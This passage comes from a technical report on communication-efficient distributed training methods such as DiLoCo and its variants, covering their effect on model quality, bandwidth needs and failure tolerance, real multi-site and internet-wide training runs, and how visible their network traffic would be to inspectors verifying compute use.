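DiLoCo easily beats the single worker over the same number of steps, but uses eight times the compute. It narrowly beats data parallelism when steps, tokens and compute are equal. It does worse than the last run, which used the same number of tokens and the same compute but took eight times as many steps with smaller batches.

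The second row is a weak baseline because its batches contain 4.2 million tokens, which is a lot for such a small model. Larger batches make the gradient less noisy, but beyond some point the model learns more from another step than from a larger batch. For a developer who wants the best model for a given amount of compute, the relevant comparison is the last row, where DiLoCo's perplexity is 2% worse. A developer with a deadline can't take eight times as many steps, so the second row is the better comparison for them.

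Adding workers lowered perplexity from 15.18 with four workers to 15.02 with eight and 14.91 with 16. With 64 workers it was 14.96, so quadrupling the compute from 16 workers did not improve perplexity.

A later experiment by the Decoupled DiLoCo Team separates the effect of extra data from that of extra workers. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters and raised the number of workers from four to 16 for part of the run. With the number of steps fixed, the extra workers processed more data and loss fell by 1.30%. With total tokens and compute fixed, loss rose by 0.23%. Data parallelism with the same extra chips showed nearly the same pattern, with loss falling by 1.41% in the first comparison and rising by 0.07% in the second. So when the number of steps is equal, most of the apparent benefit of more workers comes from the additional data.

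### Model size and number of workers

The most systematic comparison is by Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and tuned the learning rate and batch size for each method at each size. Most runs used 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute. DiLoCo used H = 30.

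For a given model size, both methods used the same number of tokens and essentially the same compute, but the number of steps differed. DiLoCo tolerated larger batches, and its best batch size grew with the number of workers, so at its best settings it could use the same data in fewer steps.

The table gives the loss for data parallelism and the percentage difference for DiLoCo:

| Parameters | Data parallelism | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
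|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Even with one worker and no updates to exchange, DiLoCo takes an outer step with momentum every 30 steps, and this alone beat data parallelism at every model size. Part of DiLoCo's strong performance is therefore unrelated to communication, and a developer with a fast network could get the same benefit. The gap between the multi-worker and one-worker versions is a fairer measure of how much infrequent exchanges reduce model quality. At 10 billion parameters, this gap is zero for two workers and about 0.5% for four.

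Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to data parallelism as models grow. The evidence for this is very consistent up to 2.4 billion parameters but weaker above that. With four workers, DiLoCo's penalty was 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion, so it had stopped shrinking. The study's fitted curves for four workers and data parallelism cross at around 4 billion parameters, so DiLoCo should have been ahead at 10 billion. The two largest models used settings predicted from the smaller ones, and slightly poor settings could explain the difference, but the penalty could also be levelling off.

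### What a higher loss costs in compute

A 0.3% difference in loss sounds negligible, but loss falls slowly as models grow. For data parallelism, Charles and colleagues fitted

loss ≈ 18.1 × N^(−0.0953)

where N here is the number of parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with N², because a model twice as large processes twice as many tokens and each token takes twice the work. To make up for a loss that is r times too high, a developer would therefore need to multiply compute by

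r^(2/0.0953) ≈ r^21

By this formula, offsetting a 1% penalty takes about 23% more compute. Training with four workers would take about 6% more compute at 10 billion parameters, and training with eight workers would take about 25% more at 2.4 billion parameters and more than twice as much at 35 million.

These conversions are rough. Between 4 and 10 billion parameters, measured loss fell more slowly than the formula predicts, and using the measured slope instead gives about 9% for four workers. The extra compute also goes into a larger model, which would take more compute to run after training.

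### Longer intervals

H = 30 is a short interval compared with the 500 steps in the original DiLoCo experiment. Charles and colleagues also tried values from 1 to 300. H = 1 did worst. Above that, loss rose with H, but less steeply for larger models. They conclude that large models can synchronize quite rarely. Douillard and colleagues had also found a mild effect at 150 million parameters, where raising H from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by 2.9%.

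Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues got a much worse result. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens with eight workers. Data parallelism reached a perplexity of 17.53, while DiLoCo reached 18.65 with H = 100, 22.67 with H = 500 and 28.17 with H = 1,000. They also report that an interval of 1,000 steps did little harm at 160 million parameters but noticeable harm at 600 million and 1.5 billion, the opposite of what Charles and colleagues found.

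The length of the run probably explains much of this. Ten billion tokens in batches of 512 × 1,024 tokens is only about 19,000 steps, which allows 190 exchanges at H = 100 but only 19 at H = 1,000. The outer momentum, at its usual setting of 0.9, builds up over roughly ten exchanges, so it has little time to take effect in a run of 19. Douillard and colleagues' run had 128 exchanges at H = 500 and started from a partly trained model.

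The two studies also differ in how they chose settings. Charles and colleagues gave larger models more data and tuned the outer learning rate separately for each H, finding that the best rate rises with H. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues kept the original DiLoCo settings and trained their smallest model on a different dataset from the other two. I expect a long, well-tuned run to come closer to Charles and colleagues' result, but they never tested intervals above 300.

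He, Zhang and colleagues provide a longer run with a long interval. They trained a model with 215 million parameters for 50,000 steps, or about 52 billion tokens, with eight workers:

| Method | Exchanges | Validation loss | Compared with data parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 50,000 | 2.7233 | |
| AutoLoCo | 73 | 2.7842 | +2.2% |
| DiLoCo, H = 500 | 100 | 2.8020 | +2.9% |
| Intervals growing from 10 to 990 steps | 100 | 2.8694 | +5.4% |
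| Intervals tied to the learning rate | 41 | 2.8793 | +5.7% |

DiLoCo's 2.9% penalty is not far above the 2.0% to 2.3% that Charles and colleagues measured for eight workers at similar model sizes with H = 30. The comparison is loose because the studies used different data and numbers of tokens, but it suggests that most of the penalty comes from using eight separate workers, and that lengthening the interval from 30 to 500 steps adds less.

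AutoLoCo reached a lower loss than DiLoCo with fewer exchanges, but not because of the longer intervals. In a test with four workers, variable intervals alone gave a slightly higher training loss than DiLoCo (2.8310 against 2.8251). The loss fell to 2.8116 only when AutoLoCo also adjusted the outer momentum and learning rate. The two schedules with the most variable intervals did worst, but they used plain averaging without outer momentum, so the table doesn't show how much the irregular timing contributed.

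### Google's longer runs

The Decoupled DiLoCo Team compared training with eight workers to data parallelism on models of up to 9 billion parameters. The models' scores, where higher is better, are averages over seven text tests, such as school science questions and reading comprehension, and seven vision tests, such as reading charts and documents.

| Model | Tokens | Text: data parallelism | Text: Decoupled DiLoCo | Vision: data parallelism | Vision: Decoupled DiLoCo |
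|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 2 billion | 260 billion | 61.8 | 62.1 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

Small differences between these scores mean little. When the team trained the 2-billion-parameter model with three ways of splitting it into fragments, the text average varied between 54.4 and 55.4 and the vision average between 35.5 and 37.6, with no clear winner. The gap of 0.3 points in the trillion-token run is well within that range. (The same test suggests that evenly sized fragments don't make the model worse.)

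On the vision benchmarks, Decoupled DiLoCo scored lower at all three model sizes in the shorter runs, which used 13 to 16 tokens per parameter, but caught up in the two runs that used 200 or more. Many developers train on far more data than the 20-token rule recommends to get a smaller model that is cheap to run, and they may therefore lose almost no quality by using Decoupled DiLoCo.

A mixture-of-experts model that activated 2.8 billion parameters per token and trained on 170 billion tokens gave similar results. Decoupled DiLoCo scored 67.9 on text and 55.1 on vision, against 68.4 and 54.9 for data parallelism. This outcome was uncertain beforehand because such models need to spread tokens evenly over their experts, and each worker could only do that for its own share of the data.

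All of these runs used H = 24, so they are good evidence that eight workers can train with frequent, small exchanges, but they provide little evidence about H = 500.

### Averaging more workers

With 16 workers instead of eight, the 2-billion-parameter model trained on 26 billion tokens scored about the same on text (54.5 against 54.4), but its vision average fell from 37.6 to 33.6. The team calls this a slight decline and expects larger models and more data to reduce it.

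The decline would have been larger with ordinary averaging. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that different workers' changes are almost perpendicular to one another. If M perpendicular changes all have length R, their average has length R/√M, so 16 workers produce an outer update a quarter as long as each worker's change. Except in the embedding table, where the changes are often not perpendicular, the team's merging method averages the lengths and directions separately, then gives the combined update the average length. With 16 workers, this method raised the text average from 52.7 to 54.5 and the vision average from 28.2 to 33.6. With eight workers, the gains were 0.3 and 3.4 points.

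Horoi and colleagues also see averaging as the weak point, and argue that DiLoCo reduces communication but combines the workers' changes less well. A better merging rule is attractive because it barely changes the traffic. In Google's method, for example, the lengths that are sent separately take up less than 0.05% as much space as the directions.

Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues found a bigger penalty at 16 workers. With the total batch size fixed and H = 100, DiLoCo's perplexity rose from 18.65 with eight workers to 19.99 with 16, while data parallelism's fell from 17.53 to 17.22. Data parallelism should give nearly the same result for any number of workers at a fixed batch size, so the change of 0.31 roughly indicates how much such runs vary by chance. The DiLoCo penalty at 16 workers is about nine times that change.

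### Changing partners and updating at different times

The gossip methods can cost more than plain DiLoCo. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues compared their variants on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with H = 100:

| Perplexity | 8 workers, 10 billion tokens | 8 workers, 30 billion tokens | 16 workers, 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 17.53 | 14.85 | 17.22 |
| Plain DiLoCo | 18.65 | 15.52 | 19.99 |
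| All-reduce and gossip | 18.80 | 15.60 | 20.70 |
| Background all-reduce | 19.42 | 15.91 | 21.39 |
| Gossip only | 19.37 | 15.83 | 22.24 |

The middle column is the fairest comparison, since 30 billion tokens is 20 per parameter. In that column, plain DiLoCo's loss is 1.6% higher than data parallelism's, and the gossip-only variant's is 2.4% higher. By the conversion above, closing these gaps would take roughly 40% and 60% more compute, respectively, though better settings might reduce both figures. The variant that keeps an all-reduce and adds gossip stays close to plain DiLoCo. Gossip alone falls furthest behind with 16 workers.

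Asynchronous updates can also reduce model quality. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained the 2-billion-parameter model on two types of chip, with eight workers whose speeds differed by 18% before the team added further random variation. When the syncer waited for all eight workers, the model scored 54.4 on text and 37.6 on vision. When it waited for only one, much as in asynchronous local SGD, the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7. With the grace window, which lets more workers join each update, the scores recovered to 55.3 and 37.0.

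This is the clearest case of a trade-off between model quality and weakening the signature, since the version whose workers act least simultaneously produced by far the worst model.

### Fewer bits per value

The Decoupled DiLoCo Team also tested how coarsely workers can round their updates. They used the 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens again, with simulated hardware failures in every run:

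| Bits per value | Change in validation loss | Text average | Vision average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | | 55.4 | 36.6 |
| 4 | +0.09% | 55.3 | 34.4 |
| 2 | +32% | 42.6 | 5.3 |
| 1 | +83% | 37.3 | 0.0 |

At 4 bits, the loss barely increased. More than half of the drop in the vision average came from one test, MMMU, whose score also varied widely between other runs. At 2 bits, the model was almost useless.

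The team apparently rounded the updates without error feedback, so their result doesn't make 2 bits a general limit. SparseLoCo also sends 2-bit values but uses error feedback, and it was used to train a 72-billion-parameter model, which would have been impossible if 2-bit updates always did this much damage.

*MuLoCo* (2026) instead replaces the inner optimizer, AdamW, with Muon, whose updates have a more consistent shape from one worker to another. MuLoCo trained better models than DiLoCo across a range of sizes, and the Decoupled DiLoCo Team names it as a possible route to stronger compression. MuLoCo is designed to produce updates that are easier to combine and compress, while SparseLoCo limits the damage after compression, so a developer could in principle use both.

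### Does the damage appear later?

After pretraining a language model, developers train it further on conversations and worked problems before releasing it. A model with a good pretraining loss could still respond badly to this further training.

Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, report exactly that. They trained a chatbot with about 550 million parameters from start to finish, using eight workers. DiLoCo exchanged updates every 100 steps in pretraining and every 30 steps afterwards, and took as many steps as data parallelism. A third version used DiLoCo for pretraining only. The final scores, in percent, were:

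| Test | Data parallelism throughout | DiLoCo throughout | DiLoCo, then data parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 33.0 | 24.7 | 24.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 43.6 | 24.0 | 24.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 7.4 | 6.1 | 3.7 |

The first two tests are multiple choice, mostly with four options, so a model that guessed would score about 25%. The third version did no better than the second, so the damage must have happened in pretraining. Acker and colleagues suggest that the workers' internal representations drifted apart and that averaging them produced a model that predicts text fairly well but can't adapt to new tasks.

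The Google team offers a simpler explanation. Acker and colleagues' DiLoCo model was already worse after pretraining, and later training doesn't close such a gap. In Google's own test, the 5-billion-parameter models from the trillion-token runs went through identical further training:

| Test | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo | Decoupled DiLoCo with simulated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 21.4 | 18.6 | 18.3 |
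| GMMLU (several languages) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 42.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 23.8 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 22.0 | 22.6 | 22.0 |

These scores are mixed but show no sign of a collapse in quality. Decoupled DiLoCo was nearly 3 points behind on knowledge and well ahead on mathematics. The mathematics test is clearly noisy, though, because the two versions of Decoupled DiLoCo differ by almost 7 points on it despite having identical text averages after pretraining.

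Google's explanation fits the size of the pretraining gap. Acker and colleagues measured a loss 0.15 to 0.20 higher than with data parallelism, which they considered in line with the scaling-law study. But Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 for the same model size and number of workers, using H = 30 and carefully chosen settings. Acker and colleagues' setup therefore made DiLoCo work unusually badly, perhaps because the interval was longer or the outer settings didn't suit their mix of Muon and AdamW.

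It's less clear why a moderately worse model should fall to the level of random guessing. Testing the drift hypothesis would require stopping a data-parallel run early, at the same loss as the DiLoCo model, and giving both models the same further training. If only the DiLoCo model fell to that level, drift would be the better explanation.

Using DiLoCo for the later training itself carries a separate risk. He, Zhang and colleagues used eight workers to fine-tune Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on conversations. Test loss was 0.8745 with data parallelism, 0.9112 with DiLoCo using 65 exchanges, and 0.8766 with AutoLoCo using 49 exchanges. Scores on a programming test were 25.6%, 15.2% and 22.6%, respectively. In this experiment, AutoLoCo avoided most of the harm from plain DiLoCo with fewer exchanges, but it still trailed data parallelism by more than 4 points on a test of following instructions.

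### What these models can show about frontier runs

The trillion-token run with 5 billion parameters, the largest controlled comparison here, took about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, using the common estimate of six per parameter per token. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, more than a thousand times as many. Nobody has published a controlled comparison near that scale, and few developers would pay to train a frontier model twice to get one.

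Some trends favor a developer who wants to spread a frontier run over a few sites. The penalty was smallest for large models, long runs and few workers. With two to four workers, the measured difference in loss at 10 billion parameters was between −0.2% and +0.3%. Frontier runs also have many steps, so even long intervals between exchanges would allow many exchanges. The main doubt is whether the settings found on small models still work at a thousand times the compute, because a frontier developer can't search for new ones.

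But each of those few workers would be a large cluster with ordinary training traffic inside it. If every worker were a single server, a run on 1,000 servers would need 1,000 workers. The comparisons with data parallelism described here stop at 16 workers, where the penalty was already growing. Batch size would also be a problem. If 1,000 workers shared a batch of 4 million tokens, each would get about 4,000 tokens per step, or two sequences of typical length, and would follow very noisy gradients until the next exchange. Giving each worker more tokens would make the total batch very large, and the 2023 experiment found no benefit from going beyond 16 workers by enlarging the total batch. The experiments therefore mainly support low-communication training between a few large clusters, the form that leaves the most traffic for an inspector inside the site to find.

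## Simulations and real runs across distant sites

Developers who use communication-efficient training risk some loss of model quality to save time. The time saved depends mostly on the speed of the link between workers. Many of the most striking published figures come from simulations. A few real runs have provided measurements, and the models they trained grew from about a billion parameters in 2024 to 100 billion in 2026.

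### Slow links and fast links

In the running example, each worker sends 35 GB, or 280 gigabits, per exchange. Let c be the time needed to compute a step (two seconds here) and m the time needed for an exchange. If the workers stop computing while they exchange data, data parallelism takes c + m per step, and plain DiLoCo takes c + m/H on average:

speed-up = (c + m) / (c + m/H)

With H = 100, this gives:

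| Link speed | One exchange | Data parallelism, per step | Plain DiLoCo, per step | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 0.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.01 s | 1.3 |
| 40 Gb/s | 7 s | 9 s | 2.07 s | 4.3 |
| 4 Gb/s | 70 s | 72 s | 2.7 s | 27 |
| 1 Gb/s | 280 s | 282 s | 4.8 s | 59 |

The first row overstates DiLoCo's advantage, because data-parallel software normally starts sending gradients during the backward pass, which takes roughly two thirds of the computing time. A transfer of 0.7 seconds can overlap almost entirely with 1.3 seconds of computing, leaving DiLoCo almost no time to save. Any loss of quality would still require extra training, so DiLoCo could easily take longer than data parallelism to produce an equally good model.

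Douillard and colleagues give a similar comparison for Streaming DiLoCo, using a model with a billion parameters and 25 billion tokens. With unlimited bandwidth, both methods take 0.67 hours. At 1 Gb/s, data parallelism takes 109 hours and Streaming DiLoCo 0.88. (Sending the 441 terabytes they list for data parallelism would take 980 hours at that speed, so they probably meant terabits. The 400-fold reduction is the same either way.)

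Tests with artificially slowed links gave similar results. *SPICE* (2026), which presents a gossip method that sends only some of the parameters, trained two small models under various bandwidth caps. The method's throughput hardly changed between 10 and 1 Gb/s, while data parallelism and two methods that send full updates slowed down.

On slower links, data parallelism becomes unusable. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues report that it kept the chips busy about 1% of the time at 100 to 200 Mb/s. Their gossip-only variant kept them busy 49% of the time at 100 Mb/s and 66% at 200 Mb/s, while the background all-reduce variant reached 56% and 100%. At 100 Mb/s, data parallelism would have taken roughly 50 times as long as these variants to process the same number of tokens. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek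 V3 (671 billion parameters) with simple data parallelism over ordinary internet connections would take 5,000 years.

### Simulated bandwidth requirements

How fast a link does each method need? Douillard and colleagues built a simulator that treats each layer's forward pass, backward pass and exchange as separate tasks and works out which ones have to wait. It calculates *compute utilization*, the share of time the chips spend computing instead of waiting for the network. These are the link speeds, in Gb/s, needed for 95% utilization, with H = 100 for all the DiLoCo methods:

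| Method | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 222 | 268 | 391 |
| Plain DiLoCo | 23 | 34 | 49 |
| Streaming DiLoCo, no overlap | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Streaming DiLoCo with overlap | 9.1 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| The same with 4-bit updates | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Plain DiLoCo sends a hundredth of the data but still needs about an eighth of the link speed. The simulated 10-billion-parameter model takes 0.8 seconds per step, so the workers compute for 80 seconds between exchanges. To spend 95% of their time computing, they can wait only about four seconds for each exchange of 160 gigabits, which requires nearly 40 Gb/s. The link is then idle for the next 80 seconds. Splitting the data into fragments and sending them while the workers compute helps because it uses that idle time.

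With both, larger models need slightly less bandwidth. Douillard and colleagues explain that a larger model takes longer to compute each step, which leaves more time to transfer data during the computation. Larger models also have more fragments, so the simulated workers exchange one every 11 steps at a billion parameters and every other step at 100 billion.

This makes the traffic of large models steadier. With two workers and 4-bit updates, the 100-billion-parameter model would average about 0.8 Gb/s on a 1.1 Gb/s link. A developer who paid for just enough bandwidth would therefore fill the link about 70% of the time, and an observer would see few long gaps. In the simulation, DeepSeek V3 needs 4 Gb/s for nearly full utilization, compared with 1,000 Gb/s for data parallelism.

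The simulator ignores the network inside each site, so its results are best read as estimates of the traffic the link between sites must carry, assuming everything else works.

Google's best-known comparison is also simulated. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* estimates that training across eight data centres needs 0.84 Gb/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gb/s for data parallelism. Both figures assume a model with 5 billion parameters, one-second steps and 95% utilization. The lower figure also assumes 4-bit updates, and it rises to 3.3 Gb/s with 16-bit updates. Compression therefore accounts for about a factor of four of the 236-fold difference, and the remaining factor of 60 comes from exchanging data less often and overlapping the transfers. With five-second steps, the requirements fall to 0.17 and 40 Gb/s.

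Traffic in a real run could exceed 0.84 Gb/s. In the team's training experiments, workers synchronized the whole model every 24 steps, which by the ring formula would average about 1.4 Gb/s for this model, even at 4 bits. The simulation probably assumed less frequent exchanges.

### Goodput when chips fail

Chip failures, like slow links, are a reason to loosen synchronization, because one broken chip can stop all the others in ordinary data parallelism. Google simulated *goodput*, the share of allocated cluster time spent on useful training steps, for clusters of up to 2.4 million chips. The simulation assumes that each chip fails once a year on average, a rate Google calls aggressive. At that rate, a chip fails about every 26 seconds in a cluster of 1.2 million.

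| Simulated chips | Data parallelism, not elastic | Elastic data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

Without elasticity, a job can't continue at reduced size after a failure. An elastic job drops the group of chips containing the broken one and continues with the rest, but all the chips must first pause for tens of seconds while the job reorganizes. In Decoupled DiLoCo, only the affected worker pauses. Each of the eight workers has 150,000 chips, so it has a failure about every three and a half minutes, and its goodput is 88%, the same as that of an elastic job on 150,000 chips.

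Google has published two different baselines from the same simulation. The paper mostly compares Decoupled DiLoCo's 88% with the 58% of elastic data parallelism. Google's blog post on the method, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), has a chart comparing 88% with 27%, which is the figure for data parallelism without elasticity, though the chart labels it only "Data-Parallel". In the same time, Decoupled DiLoCo does about 1.5 times as much useful work as elastic data parallelism and 3.3 times as much as the non-elastic version.

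Decoupled DiLoCo can also avoid delays when chips run at different speeds. In the test with two types of chip, goodput was 84% when the syncer waited for all eight workers and 100% when it didn't. In another experiment, the Decoupled DiLoCo Team doubled the number of workers for part of a run while keeping total compute fixed. Training time fell to 0.75 of the original, while data parallelism with the same extra chips took 1.02 times as long as before. If half the computation runs at double speed, the ideal result is exactly 0.75, so the reported time may have been calculated rather than measured.

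These benefits do not require a slow link, so a developer with a very large cluster could adopt Decoupled DiLoCo inside a single data centre to cope with failures. Doing so would also weaken synchronization between parts of the cluster. However, the simulated gain over elastic training is only about 11% at 150,000 chips, and it would be smaller with more reliable chips.

### Google's run across four regions

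Google also did a real run across distant sites, training a model with 12 billion parameters. According to Douillard, the run covered four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s and was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. Of the eight workers, three were in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. They completed training steps about as fast as eight workers in a single data centre.

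The 20-fold difference is plausible. A 16-bit ring all-reduce among eight workers would send 42 GB per worker for this model, which takes 67 seconds at 5 Gb/s. If a step takes a few seconds to compute, workers using data parallelism would spend nearly all their time waiting. But hardly anyone would train that way. The team reserved no extra bandwidth for the test and calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a large project would reserve enough in advance.

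NVIDIA reports training Nemotron-4 340B with better network support, on about 3,000 GPUs split between two data centres some 1,000 kilometres apart. Throughput was over 96% of what the same number of GPUs achieved at one site, partly because the software overlapped exchanges within each site with exchanges between them. So distance alone doesn't force a developer to synchronize rarely. An observer between the two sites would presumably still have recorded a large exchange at every step.

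For its 12-billion-parameter run, Google published relative step times and a timeline of chip operations, but no traffic measurements. The timeline shows that synchronization could finish within one computing step. With the team's usual 24 fragments, an average fragment would hold half a billion parameters. At 16 bits, a ring exchange would send 1.75 GB per worker, which would take about three to seven seconds at the quoted link speeds, or one to two seconds at 4 bits. An observer between regions could therefore expect frequent, similarly sized transfers among a few fixed sites throughout the run.

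### OpenDiLoCo and INTELLECT-1

The first public runs over the internet were much smaller. OpenDiLoCo, from the company Prime Intellect, reproduced DiLoCo in 2024 and trained a model with about a billion parameters across three countries on two continents, keeping the chips busy 90% to 95% of the time. Later that year, INTELLECT-1 reached 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100 GPUs.

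The one to seven minutes that Jaghouar and colleagues reported cover only the all-reduce. *Covenant-72B* reports an average of 8.3 minutes with about 14 machines, counting everything the machines did between computing phases. With 38 minutes of computing, utilization is 82%.

The published link speeds, durations and update format are enough to estimate the traffic. At 8 bits per value the update was 10 GB, so each machine in a ring of 14 would send 18.6 GB every 46 minutes, an average of only about 0.05 Gb/s. An observer with a day of flow records could find about 31 such exchanges among the same machines.

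### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B, completed in early 2026, trained a model seven times as large on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with an average of 17 and a maximum of 20 per round. Each had at least eight B200 GPUs. Participants registered on a blockchain that paid them for useful updates, and a validator checked each round's submissions and chose which to include.

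The participants used SparseLoCo. In each round they computed for 20 minutes (30 inner steps) and spent an average of 70 seconds on everything else, for a utilization of 94.5%. They sent 64 of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. They skipped the more compact encoding of positions because it took too long to compute.

The advertised compression of more than 146-fold is relative to 32-bit (4-byte) values. Relative to the 2-byte values in the running example, it is more than 73-fold, which implies that each update was about 2 GB.

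The stated link speeds are too slow to transfer the data in 70 seconds. The report assumes at most 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads. At those speeds, uploading 2 GB takes 143 seconds, and downloading the updates of 19 other participants, about 37 GB, takes ten minutes. Either the participants had faster links or much of the transfer happened outside the 70 seconds.

Each participant uploaded its update to cloud storage run by Cloudflare, and the others downloaded it from there. An observer on one participant's connection would therefore see an upload of about 2 GB and downloads of up to 37 GB every 21 minutes, all to and from a storage service that millions of other customers use. The regular timing and stable sizes would be noticeable, but addresses alone wouldn't reveal the other participants. Cloudflare could observe much more, since all the updates passed through its storage.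 The blockchain also publicly recorded the participants' identifiers.

Covenant-72B comes closest of these runs to having a published time series. Its report includes a two-hour timeline of computing and communication phases and the number of contributors in every round, but no record of bytes or flows. The number of contributors fluctuated throughout, which would have caused trouble for a detector that relied on exactly the same machines taking part in every exchange.

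There would also have been little ordinary training traffic to find inside a worker. By the rule of 16 bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model needs 1.15 TB of memory, and a server with eight B200s has around 1.5 TB. A participant with one such server could therefore keep all the exchanges of its inner steps inside the machine. As chips gain memory, participants can train larger models this way.

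The final model was good for its class. These are scores in percent from the same evaluation of all five models:

| Test | INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Consilience (40B) | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | Llama 2 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |

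K2 and Llama 2 were trained on conventional clusters and on more tokens than Covenant-72B, 1.4 and 2 trillion respectively. The models also differ in their data and training recipes, so the table can't isolate the effect of rare, compressed exchanges, though it does rule out serious damage. However, K2 and Llama 2 are old models, and Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but looks a bit old-fashioned in 2026. By the usual estimate, training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/80 of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B.

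Consilience, a different kind of internet run, used DeMo, so its traffic should have consisted of small bursts at every step. Its weak scores provide little evidence about DeMo, because the Covenant team tested an early checkpoint while the run was still in progress.

### Splitting the model itself across the internet

In all the runs above, each worker holds a complete copy of the model. Other developers divide the model among distant machines so that people with a single GPU can take part. Pluralis trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters this way on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs around the world.

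Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a larger model, with 100 billion parameters, that the company Macrocosmos trained in 2026. The model was split into 16 pipeline stages. Three GPUs held each stage, and the 48 GPUs were spread over five data centres in the United States, with median speeds of 856 Mb/s for uploads and 1,322 Mb/s for downloads. Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens to limit its cost. That is a thousandth of Covenant-72B's data, so the run is evidence about speed but not about the quality of a finished model.

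| Run | GPUs | Training phase | Synchronization phase | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 112 H100 | 38 min | 8.3 min | 82% |
| Covenant-72B | Typically up to 160 B200 | 20 min | 70 s | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B | 48 A100 | 100 min | 22 min | 82% |

Orion-100B's GPUs also had to exchange data during the training phase, so its utilization is not quite comparable with the others. Cruz puts the training speed at about 65% of what the same GPUs would reach side by side. If that figure covers only the training phase, as seems likely, the pauses for synchronization bring the overall speed down to about 53%. Those pauses came every ten inner steps, and Cruz expects that pausing every 100 steps instead would raise utilization to nearly 98%.

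The traffic between sites would look very different from DiLoCo's. During the 100-minute training phase, GPUs kept passing intermediate results from one stage to the next in messages that compression had reduced from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB. The software chose a route through the available GPUs for each batch, so a GPU might send consecutive messages to different machines. In the synchronization phase, the three GPUs of each stage averaged their part of the model, about 12.5 GB at 2 bytes per value. Some took much longer than others to upload it.

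Cruz published message sizes, median link speeds and the lengths of the phases, but no flow records. Based on those figures, an observer with access to several of the sites could expect to see almost continuous small transfers for well over an hour, followed by a few large ones, among the same 48 machines. Each machine would have only a few possible partners, which would help the observer reconstruct the order of the stages. Dividing the model into such small pieces lets developers use cheaper hardware, but it also sends traffic over the internet that would otherwise stay inside a server or cluster.

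## Tests of detectors when synchronization is weak or disguised

There appears to be no published test of a network-based classifier on DiLoCo, compressed updates or asynchronous training. Huawei Cloud and Alibaba Cloud tested their monitors on ordinary jobs, and the developers of the large runs across distant sites haven't released flow records that others could use to test a detector. Earlier sections therefore calculate the effects on traffic but can't give measured detection rates.

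Proposals for network monitoring are more developed than the evidence that they work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sketches, but does not test, a protocol in which an inspector installs tamper-evident taps on a cluster and logs random samples of the data passing through. Taps between servers would be easier to build than taps between individual chips, but would reveal less. A direct test would train the same model several times with different synchronization intervals and worker sizes, record the flows inside and between workers, mix them with inference traffic, and count the missed runs and false alarms.

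The nearest existing tests measure chips or electricity. Some of them disturb the synchronization deliberately, and others would work without any exchange between workers.

### Chip counters on a single server

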